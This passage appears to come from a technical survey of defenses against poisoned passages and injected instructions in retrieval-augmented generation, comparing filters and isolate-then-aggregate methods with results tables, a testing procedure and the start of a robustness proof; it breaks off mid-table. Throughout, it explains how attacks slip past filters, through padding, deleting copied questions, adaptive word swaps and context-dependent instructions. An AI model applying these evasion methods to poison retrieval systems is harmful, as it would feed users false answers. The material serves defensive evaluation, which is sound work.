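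Using a separate encoder from the retriever's in layer 1 made no measurable difference. When Munir and colleagues used the retriever's encoder instead, attack success with reworded questions was 33% rather than 32%. They also withdrew any claim that TRIS beats TrustRAG against such attacks, because the two performed about equally in a test of 30 questions once TrustRAG's check against the model's knowledge was turned on.

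TRIS also depends on retrieving many passages. With five, attack success was between 85% and 93%, which Munir and colleagues attribute to unreliable clustering of so few passages. TRIS's fallback may also have contributed, because when the filters reject every passage, TRIS logs a warning and gives the model the original set. If all five passages are poisoned and layer 2 correctly rejects them, the model still receives them.

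## Testing a filter before relying on it

TRIS succeeded against the simple form of PoisonedRAG mostly because the poisoned passages copied the question. In their October 2026 audit, Kumar and Sahaym tested whether other filters depend on similar habits in how researchers write poisoned passages. They ran seven published filters and three versions of their own on four corpora (general knowledge, medical, financial and legal). The attacks were PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, an injected instruction and a jamming blocker. Each combination of corpus and attack had 40 test questions with ten retrieved passages each, and every filter judged the same passages.

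### Deleting the copied question

PoisonedRAG's released code adds a copy of the question to every poisoned passage, but the archive Zou and colleagues published contains only the false text. Researchers who run the code therefore test a filter on different passages from those who download the archive. Kumar and Sahaym tried both versions on Natural Questions and changed nothing else.

| Filter | Miss rate, with question | Miss rate, without | False positives, with question | False positives, without |
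|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard (Cheng and colleagues) | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Check for the question only | 0.0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

The baseline in the bottom row, which Kumar and Sahaym built, does little more than check whether a passage contains the question. It beat RAGuard on both measures when the passages contained the question, so a good score on such passages is no evidence that a filter can detect anything else.

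The retriever still returned 93% of the attacker's passages after the deletion shortened them, down from 99%. Kumar and Sahaym expect a larger drop in a corpus of millions. TrustRAG and RAGDefender were less affected because the five passages planted for each question were still near-copies of each other.

### Padding with shuffled words

Length can also reveal poisoned passages. In the medical corpus, they were typically about 40 words long, outside the normal range for clean passages. A detector that only counted words caught all the poisoned passages and removed no clean ones.

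Kumar and Sahaym removed this cue by padding the poisoned passages to a normal length. Padding with real medical sentences also adds fluency and genuine content, either of which could make a filter fail, so they ran a second version with the added words in random order. The miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage rose from 0.0% to 82.7% with shuffled words and to 78.1% with real sentences. The padding probably also made the near-copies less alike, so TrustRAG's failures may be due to reduced similarity as much as to length.

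RAGuard, by contrast, missed 51.9% of the passages padded with real sentences and none of those padded with shuffled words. Fluent padding lowers a passage's average surprise and nonsense raises it, so the failure came from the padding's content, not its length. Kumar and Sahaym highlighted a similar failure of the perplexity filter in an earlier draft but withdrew that result after running the test with shuffled words.

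The most important cue depends on the corpus. On the medical corpus, deleting the question raised the miss rate of their own filter by 1 percentage point, while padding raised it by 98. On the financial corpus, the increases were 42 points and 1 point. A tester who tried only one of these edits could easily conclude that the filter was robust.

### Good ranking with a useless threshold

Many filters give each passage a suspicion score and remove those above a threshold. Researchers often summarize how well the scores work by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

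AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose clean passages score between 0.01 and 0.05, poisoned ones score 0.99, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter catches every poisoned passage, and its AUROC is 1. If the attacker then pads the poisoned passages and their scores fall to 0.2, the AUROC stays at 1 because they still rank above every clean passage, but the filter now lets them all through.

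Kumar and Sahaym's own filter had a similar problem on the medical corpus. With shuffled padding, its AUROC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of poisoned passages at the threshold it was using. At a threshold that removed 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32.1%. The filter had learned to associate short passages with poisoning, so it treated longer ones as safe. When they rebuilt it without the length feature, it missed only 2.6%.

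Changing the threshold can repair some of this damage. For passages padded with real sentences, a new threshold lowered the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% but also removed another 1.5% of clean passages. But when Kumar and Sahaym removed both the question and the length cue, AUROC on the medical corpus fell to 0.503, about the level of chance, so no threshold would have helped.

An operator can also derive a threshold from costs. If letting a poisoned passage through is ρ times as harmful as removing a clean one, the filter should remove a passage when its probability of being poisoned is at least

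τ = 1/(1 + ρ)

With ρ = 20, for example, it should remove anything with a probability of 4.8% or more. Kumar and Sahaym compared this rule with an ordinary 50% threshold and with a version that adjusts for source trust. In 12 of 26 test conditions, all three made the same decision on every passage, mostly because the scores were bunched near 0 and 1. In a few of those conditions, ρ was 1, which makes the first two rules identical. An operator cannot use a test in which all the rules agree to choose a threshold.

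### What published evaluations leave out

Kumar and Sahaym also examined 21 published evaluations of RAG defenses. At least eight used poisoned passages that contained the target question. Another five had a length or repetition cue instead. In the tests of D-SCAN, a filter based on the model's attention, every clean passage had exactly 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162, so counting words gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations had none of these cues, and the publications for the other six did not give enough detail to tell.

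Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the setting the filter would use. Three evaluations were described as covering passages without the copied question, and none of these reported false positives. One of the three was TrustRAG's, where Zhou and colleagues say they delete the question by default, but their released attack code always includes it.

Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code for TrustRAG's first stage and for RAGDefender on the released PoisonedRAG passages, because their own versions of the filters might differ from the originals. When they supplied five clean and five poisoned passages, TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the poisoned ones and 12.2% of the clean ones. RAGDefender removed 88.4% of the poisoned ones and 5.2% of the clean ones.

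They then gave the filters only the five passages that the retriever ranked highest, as the released code does. All five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions, and TrustRAG returned an empty context for 84. An empty context stops the attack but leaves the model with only its parametric knowledge, and a removal rate of 99% does not reveal this. Without the copied question, the retriever returned an average of 2.4 poisoned passages per question. TrustRAG removed 85.0% of these and RAGDefender 59.6%.

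### How far to trust the audit

The audit was small. Its corpora had 21,000 to 34,000 passages, while most studies in this field use millions. Kumar and Sahaym used one retriever and no reranker, and they set the filters' thresholds using at most 200 clean passages. They also generated the poisoned passages themselves, from published templates, in 15 of the 16 combinations of corpus and attack. The exception was PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, so the results from deleting the question are the most reliable.

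Apart from the run of released code, the audit used reimplementations of the published filters, which can contain mistakes. An earlier draft reported that DRS, a filter that looks for unusual shifts in passages' vectors, caught nearly everything. But it was also removing most of the clean passages, which Kumar and Sahaym traced to an error in their reimplementation. Fixing the error lowered DRS's false-positive rate on Natural Questions from 98.5% to 15.4%.

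The audit was also unfair to ReliabilityRAG, a defense that keeps the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other. Kumar and Sahaym's version missed 93.5% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions and removed 45.8% of the clean ones. But the method needs most of the passages to be clean. In this test, about five of the ten were poisoned and agreed with each other, so the largest consistent set could easily have been the attacker's.

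### Thirteen attacks against seven defenses

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 13 attacks against seven defenses on full-size corpora, with 100 questions for each type of attack and k = 5. Two of the defenses are filters, one based on perplexity and the other on unusually long vectors. A third, TrustRAG, ran with both of its stages. The other four, which don't remove passages, are RobustRAG, paraphrasing (which rewords the query), InstructRAG (which has the model explain how the passages support its answer), and AstuteRAG (which merges the passages with what the model already knows). The table shows attack success on Natural Questions for six of the attacks, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model.

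| Attack | No defense | Perplexity | Vector length | Paraphrasing | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, copied question | 62% | 60% | 61% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 31% | 5% |
| Injected instruction | 94% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 41% | 42% | 28% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, written by a language model | 88% | 89% | 89% | 83% | 62% | 69% | 26% | 4% |
| Jamming by instruction | 85% | 85% | 85% | 88% | 7% | 8% | 53% | 1% |
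| Jamming by optimized text | 59% | 63% | 63% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AgentPoison (refusal on a trigger) | 99% | 100% | 100% | 48% | 4% | 8% | 49% | 2% |

The two simple filters did not help. TrustRAG did far better than anything else, but in most settings its accuracy under attack was more than 20% below that of an ordinary system with no attack. Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that the first stage often removed every retrieved passage, even when all of them were clean. This fits the empty contexts in the audit.

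TrustRAG's result against CorruptRAG should also be read with caution. Judging by the retrieval scores, more than nine in ten of the retrieved passages were the attacker's, so Zhang and colleagues must have planted several per question. This gave TrustRAG near-copies to find, although the attack needs only one passage. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a single passage of the same type succeeded on 85% to 95% of Natural Questions queries across four GPT models, compared with 52% to 69% for a single PoisonedRAG passage.

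Zhang and colleagues also added correct passages to the corpus. With five per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11%, and with 30 it fell to 3%. CorruptRAG's rate fell from 88% to 50% with five and to 20% with 30. But every added passage began with the target question, as the poisoned ones did, which made the added passages unusually easy to retrieve. A company could do something similar by publishing FAQ entries for the questions it most wants to protect, but it can't anticipate every question.

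The results also depended on the setup. Phantom, the trigger-word attack, never succeeded when the retriever used cosine similarity, but succeeded 97% of the time with dot products. Any filter tested against it with cosine similarity would have appeared to block it every time. PoisonedRAG's success rate rose from 62% to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the false passages instead of GPT-4o-mini, so a tester who uses a cheaper model to write the attack may overrate the defense.

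### A falsehood split across two passages

*InceptionRAG* (2026) presents an attack that splits a false claim between two passages. Neither passage states the false answer, but a model that reads both infers it. In the tests, two passages were planted among ten, so most of the text was clean. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Defense | PoisonedRAG | InceptionRAG |
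|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 88.0% |
| AV Filter | 16.7% | 72.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction filter | 20.1% | 56.5% |
| RAGForensics | 9.2% | 48.0% |
| FilterRAG | 3.4% | 40.6% |
| RAGDefender | 1.0% | 28.9% |

This is a fairer test of the contradiction filter than the audit's, and the filter still let the attack succeed more than half the time. The comparison with PoisonedRAG is less fair, because InceptionRAG's attacker could query the system up to 25 times per question and adjust the text. The planted passages still began with the question, and nobody tested a filter that checks whether a passage begins that way. The tests did not include false-positive rates.

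More capable models were easier to fool, presumably because they are better at combining the two passages. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on Llama 2 7B, so testing a defense on a small model could make it look better than it is. Having the model answer from each passage separately lowered the attack's success rate but clearly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions.

### One poisoned passage in 10,000

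In most of these experiments, a large share of the retrieved passages were poisoned, but almost none would be in ordinary use. Even a filter with a low false-positive rate could then flag more clean passages than poisoned ones.

Suppose one retrieved passage in 10,000 is poisoned, and a filter catches every poisoned passage but also removes 5% of clean ones. Out of 10,000 passages, it removes the poisoned one and about 500 clean ones, so only about 0.2% of its removals are correct. If half of the passages were poisoned, as in the audit's PoisonedRAG tests, about 95% of the same filter's removals would be correct.

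At ten passages per query, 10,000 passages correspond to 1,000 queries. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that a query loses at least one clean passage is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. About 400 queries therefore lose clean passages for every poisoned passage the filter stops. These losses matter most when the lost passage was the only one with the answer, or when a person has to review each removal.

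For half of the removals to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that a filter meets that standard, a tester would need to run it on about 30,000 clean passages without a single false positive. Kumar and Sahaym used only 200.

The same problem affects filters that report probabilities. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated theirs on data in which 34% of passages were poisoned. If only one passage in 10,000 were poisoned, a passage that their filter rated 50% likely to be poisoned would have a probability of only about 0.02%. An operator who applied the cost formula to the uncorrected score would remove far too many passages.

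### A test procedure

A developer can use these steps to check a filter before relying on it. They build on the audit's recommendations, with some additions from the other studies.

1. Set up the whole system as users will meet it, including the reranker and the answering model, and confirm that the attack works when the filter is off. Yang and colleagues found that a reranker alone stopped much of PoisonedRAG, and a filter shouldn't get the credit for that.
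2. Profile the poisoned passages before running the filter. Count how many contain the target question word for word, how many fall within the normal length range for clean passages (the 5th to 95th percentile), and how many near-copies each question has. Then run detectors that use only one of these cues. The filter needs to beat them.
3. Remove each cue separately, then all of them together. Delete the question, pad the passages with shuffled words, and plant one passage instead of five. Where every clean passage has the same length, as in the audit's legal corpus, check that padding doesn't make the poisoned ones stand out by being too long.
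4. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and set the threshold on clean passages from ordinary queries. Keep that threshold for every version of the attack, and report the miss rate and the false-positive rate together. Also count the queries left with no passages at all.
5. After every edit, index the passages again and check that the retriever still returns them and that they still support the false answer. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both cues from the medical passages, their filter missed every one that was retrieved, but the retriever returned only 18% of them.
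6. Run an adaptive attack against the filter.

For the last step, Kumar and Sahaym started from genuine passages and changed only the fact they wanted to falsify. They then replaced words one at a time, querying their filter up to 500 times per passage to check whether it would accept the result. The filter missed 97.7% of the finished passages, and the retriever still returned 87%. They also ran the same passages, unchanged, through the other filters. RAGuard missed 89.7% and RAGDefender missed 36.8%. TrustRAG's first stage missed only 6.9%, but it removed 48.7% of the clean passages.

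It is unclear how much of this was due to the adaptive attack. Kumar and Sahaym describe the starting passages as the version without the copied question, but RAGuard missed only 16.2% of them, much closer to its result for passages with the question. The figures for the other filters are also probably too low, since an attacker who tuned the passages to one of those filters would likely get more of them through.

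## Answering from each passage separately and combining the answers

When a model reads all the retrieved passages in one prompt, a single poisoned passage that gets past the filter can change the answer. Isolate-then-aggregate defenses avoid this by having the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, in a separate call. With ten passages in ten calls, one planted passage can spoil only one of the ten answers. The defense must then combine the answers so that the spoiled one doesn't determine the final answer.

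### How RobustRAG combines the answers

Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG splits the k passages into groups of ω consecutively ranked passages and gets one answer from each group. The default is one passage per group. Larger groups give the model more passages in each call but leave fewer answers to combine. When ω = k, the method is ordinary RAG.

A majority vote works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, because "Mount Everest," "Everest is the highest" and "Sagarmatha" (the mountain's Nepali name) would count as three different answers. RobustRAG's first method therefore counts keywords:

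1. Ask the model to answer from each passage alone, or to say "I don't know" if the passage has no relevant information. Call the number of actual answers n.
2. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting each keyword at most once per answer.
3. Keep the keywords whose count is at least μ = min(αn, β). For short answers, α is 0.2 and β is 3.
4. Give the model the question and the surviving keywords in alphabetical order, without any passages, and ask for a final answer.

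Suppose the retriever returns ten passages for the question about the highest mountain, and three of them produce "I don't know." Of the other seven answers, three are "Mount Everest," two are "Everest is the highest," one is "Sagarmatha," and one, from the planted passage, is "Mount Fuji." The threshold is min(1.4, 3) = 1.4, so a keyword has to appear in at least two answers. "Everest" appears in five, "Mount" in four and "highest" in two. "Fuji" and "Sagarmatha" appear in one each, so RobustRAG drops them, and the model answers from the other three words. RobustRAG counts a keyword only once per answer, so a planted passage can't raise the count for "Fuji" by making the model repeat it.

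The method is less robust than this example suggests. If the attacker controlled two passages, "Fuji" would be kept too, and the alphabetical list wouldn't show that "Everest" had more support. When few of the other passages are useful, the attacker needs only one. With five answers or fewer, αn is at most 1, so every keyword is kept and the model has to choose between "Everest" and "Fuji".

RobustRAG's second method combines the passages while the model is writing. At each step, the model calculates the probability of every next token from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up these probabilities. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG writes that token. Otherwise, it writes the token that the model would choose without any passages.

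Suppose the answer so far is "The highest mountain is Mount." Six clean passages each give "Everest" a probability of 0.9 and "Fuji" 0.02, while the planted passage gives "Fuji" a probability of 1. The totals are 5.4 and 1.12. The gap of 4.28 exceeds the threshold η = 4, so RobustRAG writes "Everest." With only four clean passages, the gap would be 2.52, and the model would continue from its parametric knowledge. Xiang and colleagues set η to 0 for short answers and to 1 or 4 for biographies, where the model can often infer the next word from the sentence so far. Unlike the keyword method, which works with any model, this method needs the model's token probabilities.

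### Attack results for RobustRAG

Xiang and colleagues tested both methods on 100 questions each from RealtimeQA and Natural Questions, and on 50 biography requests. Google Search supplied ten passages per query, and the attacker controlled one of them. Each cell gives the attack success rate with Mistral 7B, then with Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Planted text | Ordinary RAG | Keywords | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
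| RealtimeQA | Instruction | 66% / 97% | 15% / 12% | 5% / 5% |
| RealtimeQA | False text | 80% / 76% | 15% / 11% | 11% / 3% |
| Natural Questions | Instruction | 85% / 93% | 11% / 10% | 7% / 6% |
| Natural Questions | False text | 37% / 38% | 12% / 9% | 7% / 5% |
| Biographies | Instruction | 100% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Biographies | False text | 86% / 44% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Decoding stopped more attacks than keywords did, but it didn't always give more correct answers. Under the instruction attack on RealtimeQA, Mistral's accuracy was 57% with decoding and 72% with keywords, compared with 5% for ordinary RAG. Neither attack was adaptive. For some queries, though, Xiang and colleagues proved limits on an attack's effect that also hold for adaptive attacks, because one passage can change a keyword's count or a token's total by at most one.

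RobustRAG has done less well in tests with five passages instead of ten. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question and used Llama 3.1 8B to answer. RobustRAG reduced attack success only from 22% to 15% on Natural Questions and from 33% to 22% on HotpotQA. The threshold may be the reason. With k = 5, αn cannot exceed 1 at the default setting, so if Wei and colleagues used the keyword method with that setting, it removed no keywords. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports that a single planted document still succeeded on 20% to 43% of questions against a defense of this kind.

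### The largest set of passages that agree

RobustRAG's keyword method throws the passages away before the final answer, so long answers lose detail. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to choose which passages to trust, then give those passages to the model in full. They also use search rank, because an attacker will find it harder to reach the top of the results than the bottom of the first page. Their method works as follows:

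1. Get an answer from each passage alone, and drop the passages that lead to "I don't know."
2. Compare every pair of answers using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or does neither.
3. Build a contradiction graph, in which each passage is a node and an edge joins two passages if the NLI model gives their answers more than a 50% probability of contradicting each other.
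4. Find the largest set of passages with no edges between them. If several sets tie, compare them from the top rank down and choose the one with the higher-ranked passage at the first difference.
5. Have the model answer the question from the passages in that set.

Suppose the retriever returns five passages. The first three are genuine and lead to the answer "Everest." The last two are planted, with passage 4 leading to "Fuji" and passage 5 to "Everest or Fuji." The NLI model finds that passage 4 contradicts passages 1, 2 and 3, and that passage 5 contradicts only passage 3, so the graph has four edges. Two sets of three passages have no edges inside them, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The first set wins the tie because passage 3 ranks above passage 5, so the language model sees only genuine passages. If passages 3 and 5 had swapped ranks, the same rule would have selected the set containing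 the planted passage.

Finding the largest set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But for k up to 20, a computer can check every subset, at most about a million, in milliseconds.

For larger k, Shen and colleagues use sampling. With k = 50, they draw two passages at random, get an answer from the pair, repeat this 20 times, and build the graph from the 20 answers. Each passage is 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it, so the top passage is drawn about four times on average in the 40 draws, while the passage at rank 50 is drawn in only about 2% of queries.

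The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with ten passages, one of which contained an injected instruction. Each cell gives the accuracy with that passage at rank 1, then at rank 10.

| Answering model | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG, keywords | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.0% / 13.6% | 44.4% / 44.0% | 54.8% / 58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37.4% / 9.6% | 50.4% / 52.2% | 57.0% / 59.0% |
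| GPT-4o-mini | 31.2% / 41.0% | 57.6% / 59.4% | 59.6% / 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG's lead over RobustRAG was larger on biographies. With GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG scored 78 out of 100 when the attack was at rank 1 and 79 when it was at rank 10, while RobustRAG scored 60 and 61.

How much the defense helped against false text depended on the questions. When a false passage ranked first on Natural Questions, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 56.8% with the defense and 56.4% without it. On RealtimeQA, the defense raised accuracy from 43% to 70%.

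Relying on rank also helps an attacker whose passage reaches the top. In tests on RealtimeQA with 50 passages and Mistral 7B, a planted passage at rank 1 remained in the final selection for 61.4% of queries, compared with 0.8% for one at rank 50. Attack success was about 22% at rank 1 and 1% at rank 50.

Shen and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that produced answers like "Everest or Fuji," which the NLI model rarely marks as contradicting "Everest." The planted passage at rank 1 now survived for 72.4% of queries. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model often picked the correct half of the answer.

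Shen and colleagues did not test a passage whose message depends on the surrounding documents. An attacker could write an instruction to answer "Everest" if this is the only document and "Fuji" otherwise. The passage would look consistent when the model read it alone, then take effect in the last step, when ReliabilityRAG puts the selected passages into one prompt. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this gap but consider the attack less practical. RobustRAG with one passage per group doesn't have this weakness, because the model never sees two passages together.

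### Answers that change over time

Web pages can also contradict each other because some are out of date. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, designed a defense for questions whose answers change, such as who runs a company. RADAR also starts with separate answers and an NLI model, but it uses the strength of each agreement or contradiction instead of a yes-or-no edge. It then marks each passage as "keep" or "discard" in the way that gives the lowest total cost:

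- Discarding passage i costs Sᵢ, which is high if the passage ranks well and agrees with other well-supported passages.
- Keeping passage i costs Fᵢ, which measures how strongly the other passages contradict it, with well-supported ones counting for more.
- Keeping one passage of a pair and discarding the other costs Mᵢⱼ, the strength of their agreement.

Suppose two passages support Everest and one supports Fuji. Discarding the Fuji passage carries no penalty, because no other passage agrees with it. If the NLI model rates its contradiction with each Everest passage at 0.95, keeping it carries a penalty of 0.95, so RADAR discards it. Choosing which passages to keep is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms can solve exactly without checking every subset of passages.

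RADAR also remembers its last answer and adds it to the next graph as an extra node. The cost of discarding the old answer is

S = πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − L))

where π is the average support it had from the earlier passages, and L is its average support from the new ones. If both are 0.8, the cost is 0.94. If support from the new passages is only 0.1, the cost falls to 0.31. A matching formula uses contradictions to set the cost of keeping the old answer.

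Chen and colleagues tested RADAR with a DeepSeek model on 500 questions whose answers change over time, using 50 web pages per question at each point in time. The table lists accuracy followed by attack success, with the attack at rank 1.

| Defense | Injected instruction | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 12.4% / 87.0% | 25.7% / 53.2% |
| RobustRAG | 61.3% / 18.6% | 45.0% / 34.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 53.6% / 42.7% | 53.9% / 27.5% |
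| RADAR | 63.6% / 17.9% | 63.6% / 17.5% |

The other defenses have no memory, so Chen and colleagues gave each of them all the earlier pages along with the new ones. Those older pages may explain part of RADAR's lead. On RealtimeQA, with ten passages and no changes over time, RADAR and ReliabilityRAG were both 69% accurate against an instruction at rank 1 and 70% accurate against false text at the same rank.

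The memory could also preserve a mistake. If an attack succeeds once, the false answer counts as evidence in later queries until enough new passages contradict it. The first page to report a genuine change is also weighed against both the remembered answer and the older pages.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

A passage can be right about where someone was born and wrong about a prize they won, so keeping or discarding whole passages works poorly for long answers. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, treat each retrieved sentence as a separate claim. Unlike the other defenses in this section, MIRAGE doesn't ask the model for an answer from each passage. It works as follows:

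1. Find pairs of claims from different passages that share enough words, and use an NLI model to mark each pair as supporting or contradictory.
2. Search for evidence against the leading claims.
3. Score each claim by how many others support it, with smaller contributions from the quality of its website and its retrieval score.
4. Remove claims one at a time as long as doing so improves the total, which rewards high scores and agreement and penalizes contradictions.
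5. If the remaining claims contain few contradictions and come from enough different websites, have the model write its answer from them alone. Otherwise, ignore the retrieved text and have the model answer from its parametric knowledge.

Eletter and colleagues made polluted passages by having GPT-4o-mini edit genuine ones to change a fact, reverse a claim, add a misleading emphasis or invent details. They measured factuality on four sets of long-answer questions, using a score that rises with the number of supported claims in an answer and falls with the number of unsupported ones. The table shows the average score for GPT-4o-mini, which was 75.9 without retrieval.

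| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half polluted | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All polluted | 39.9 | 78.0 |

When all the passages were polluted, the check in step 5 rejected the retrieved text for every query, so the model scored 78.0 using only what it had learned in training. When half of the passages were polluted, the check accepted the remaining claims for about half of the queries. It also rejected the retrieved text for 13% of queries whose passages were all clean.

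RobustRAG gave mixed results in the half-polluted test. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored below ordinary RAG on three of the four question sets, including AlpacaFact, where it scored 45.8 compared with 58.9, but with Qwen3 8B it beat ordinary RAG on all four. This test had a far higher share of bad passages than Xiang and colleagues' own tests.

MIRAGE depends on false claims contradicting each other. They often did in this test because GPT-4o-mini edited the passages without coordinating the changes. An attacker would make the same false claim in every planted passage, and Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that repeated misinformation may look trustworthy. When everything was polluted, removing the requirement for several websites lowered the score from 78.0 to 57.3. An attacker could try to meet that requirement by posting on several sites.

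### Questions that need more than one passage

Isolation fails when no single passage contains the answer. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) gives the example of a question about where to catch a Greyhound bus in the city where the performer of *Darlings* started a band. One passage identifies *Darlings* as an album by Kevin Drew, another says that his band formed in Toronto, and a third says that Greyhound buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. A model given only the third passage has no basis for connecting it with the question, so it should output "I don't know." ReliabilityRAG does give the model several passages together, but only after dropping those that led to "I don't know."

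Wei and colleagues tested RobustRAG on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. With no attack, it lowered accuracy from 81% to 46% with Mistral-Nemo and from 81% to 43% with GPT-4o. Without any retrieved passages, the two models scored 71% and 82%, much higher than with RobustRAG. On Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough, RobustRAG lowered accuracy by only 5 and 11 points.

Larger groups help only if the necessary passages fall into the same group. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each, which would also help with retrieval. According to *DeFT-RAG*, a single search found all the necessary passages for only 7% of three-step questions in one dataset. But *PAR²-RAG* (2026) notes that mistakes in early steps can carry over into later ones. If each of three steps had an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, the chain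 would fail about 27% of the time. Splitting the question into three would also give the attacker three questions to target instead of one.

Isolation does weaken InceptionRAG's split falsehoods, but it cannot block that kind of inference without also blocking the genuine kind.

### Few useful passages

Ten retrieved passages may provide far fewer than ten useful votes. Shen and colleagues searched Google for their test questions and found the correct answer word for word in only 26% of the passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Some of the other passages may have given the answer in different words, but an attacker with three passages could often match or outnumber the passages that clearly stated the correct answer.

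Letting the model say "I don't know" removes irrelevant passages from the vote, but it also gives each planted passage more weight. If only two genuine passages mention Everest and one planted passage mentions Fuji, RobustRAG's threshold falls to 0.6 and "Fuji" passes it. ReliabilityRAG would still choose Everest by two to one. If only one genuine passage were left, the sets would tie and it would choose by search rank.

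In tests with several planted passages, Shen and colleagues replaced irrelevant passages with reworded versions of relevant ones, so that every clean passage contained the answer. When they planted instructions in the bottom four of ten passages on RealtimeQA, accuracy with Mistral 7B was about 52% for ReliabilityRAG and 26% for RobustRAG. Both would probably do worse on ordinary search results, where fewer clean passages would contain the answer and offset the planted ones.

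### Several copies of one lie

Isolation limits each passage to one vote, but an attacker can plant several passages. Wei and colleagues planted one to five documents supporting the same false answer, picking one of three attack methods at random for each document. The table shows attack success with k = 5 and Llama 3.1 8B, first for ordinary RAG, then for RobustRAG.

| Planted documents | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
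|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% / 22% | 22% / 15% | 20% / 15% |
| 2 | 50% / 28% | 32% / 30% | 34% / 22% |
| 3 | 64% / 43% | 41% / 40% | 46% / 31% |
| 4 | 78% / 73% | 55% / 50% | 58% / 48% |
| 5 | 88% / 84% | 64% / 58% | 66% / 56% |

An attacker with three or more documents may hold most of the votes, in which case a rule that rewards agreement favors the false answer. A contradiction graph has the same problem because copies of one lie don't contradict each other and can form the largest set. Removing near-copies before the vote would help against careless attackers, but this attack mixed three methods, so its documents were less alike than copies from a single method.

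Wei and colleagues' own defense, ShieldRAG, searches for more evidence instead of taking a vote. It gets a separate answer from each passage, then runs a new search for each candidate answer, excluding passages already used. The model then weighs the new evidence along with its parametric knowledge. With five planted documents, attacks succeeded 14% of the time on HotpotQA, 5% on Natural Questions and 10% on MS-MARCO.

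When ShieldRAG's second search could retrieve the used passages again, attack success on Natural Questions rose from 5% to 19%. The attacker in these tests had at most five documents per question, so one who planted more might have enough left to influence the second search even when the used passages are excluded. Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who rewrote the five documents to get past ShieldRAG's first filter, which checks how many words each document shares with the query. Ten rewrites per question raised attack success on HotpotQA from 20% to 27%.

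## Proving a bound on what a few poisoned passages can do

Rewriting the planted documents made attacks on ShieldRAG more successful, and a more persistent attacker might have done even better. But isolate-then-aggregate defenses limit how much each passage can affect the answer, so for some queries a defender can work out the most damage that any k' planted passages could do.

### τ-robustness

Xiang and colleagues define the guarantee for one query at a time. They score a response r against a reference answer a with a function M(r, a). For short answers, the score is 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and 0 if it does not. A defense has τ-robustness on a query if

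M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that an attacker can cause by injecting k′ passages

The attacker knows the query, the corpus, the model and the defense, and can write anything in the poisoned passages and give them any rank. A value of τ = 1 means the correct answer survives every such attack, while τ = 0 means there is no guarantee. Certified accuracy is the average of τ over a set of test queries.

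Running attacks cannot establish τ, because there are infinitely many possible passages and a defense that survives a thousand of them may fail against the next. A proof can cover them all by listing the possible effects of a passage instead of the possible texts. When the model reads each passage alone, a planted passage produces one answer, which adds at most one vote. This holds whether the passage contains a false statement, an injected instruction or an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

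### The majority-vote certificate

The simplest certificate is for multiple-choice questions, where the system can count votes directly. The retriever returns k passages in total, so k' injected passages push out k' genuine ones. The attacker can't reorder the genuine passages, so the lowest-ranked k' drop out and the top k − k' always stay.

Let A be the number of votes for the winning answer among those top k − k' passages, and B the number for the runner-up. The attacker can add at most k' votes to B. They can't reduce A, because the model reads the clean passages separately from the planted ones. The winner is therefore safe if B + k' < A, or

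A − B > k′

Suppose ten clean passages on the highest mountain, in rank order, lead to the answers E, E, K, E, E, abstain, E, K, E, E, where E is Everest and K is K2.

| Planted passages (k') | Clean passages left | Votes for Everest | Votes for K2 | Lead | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
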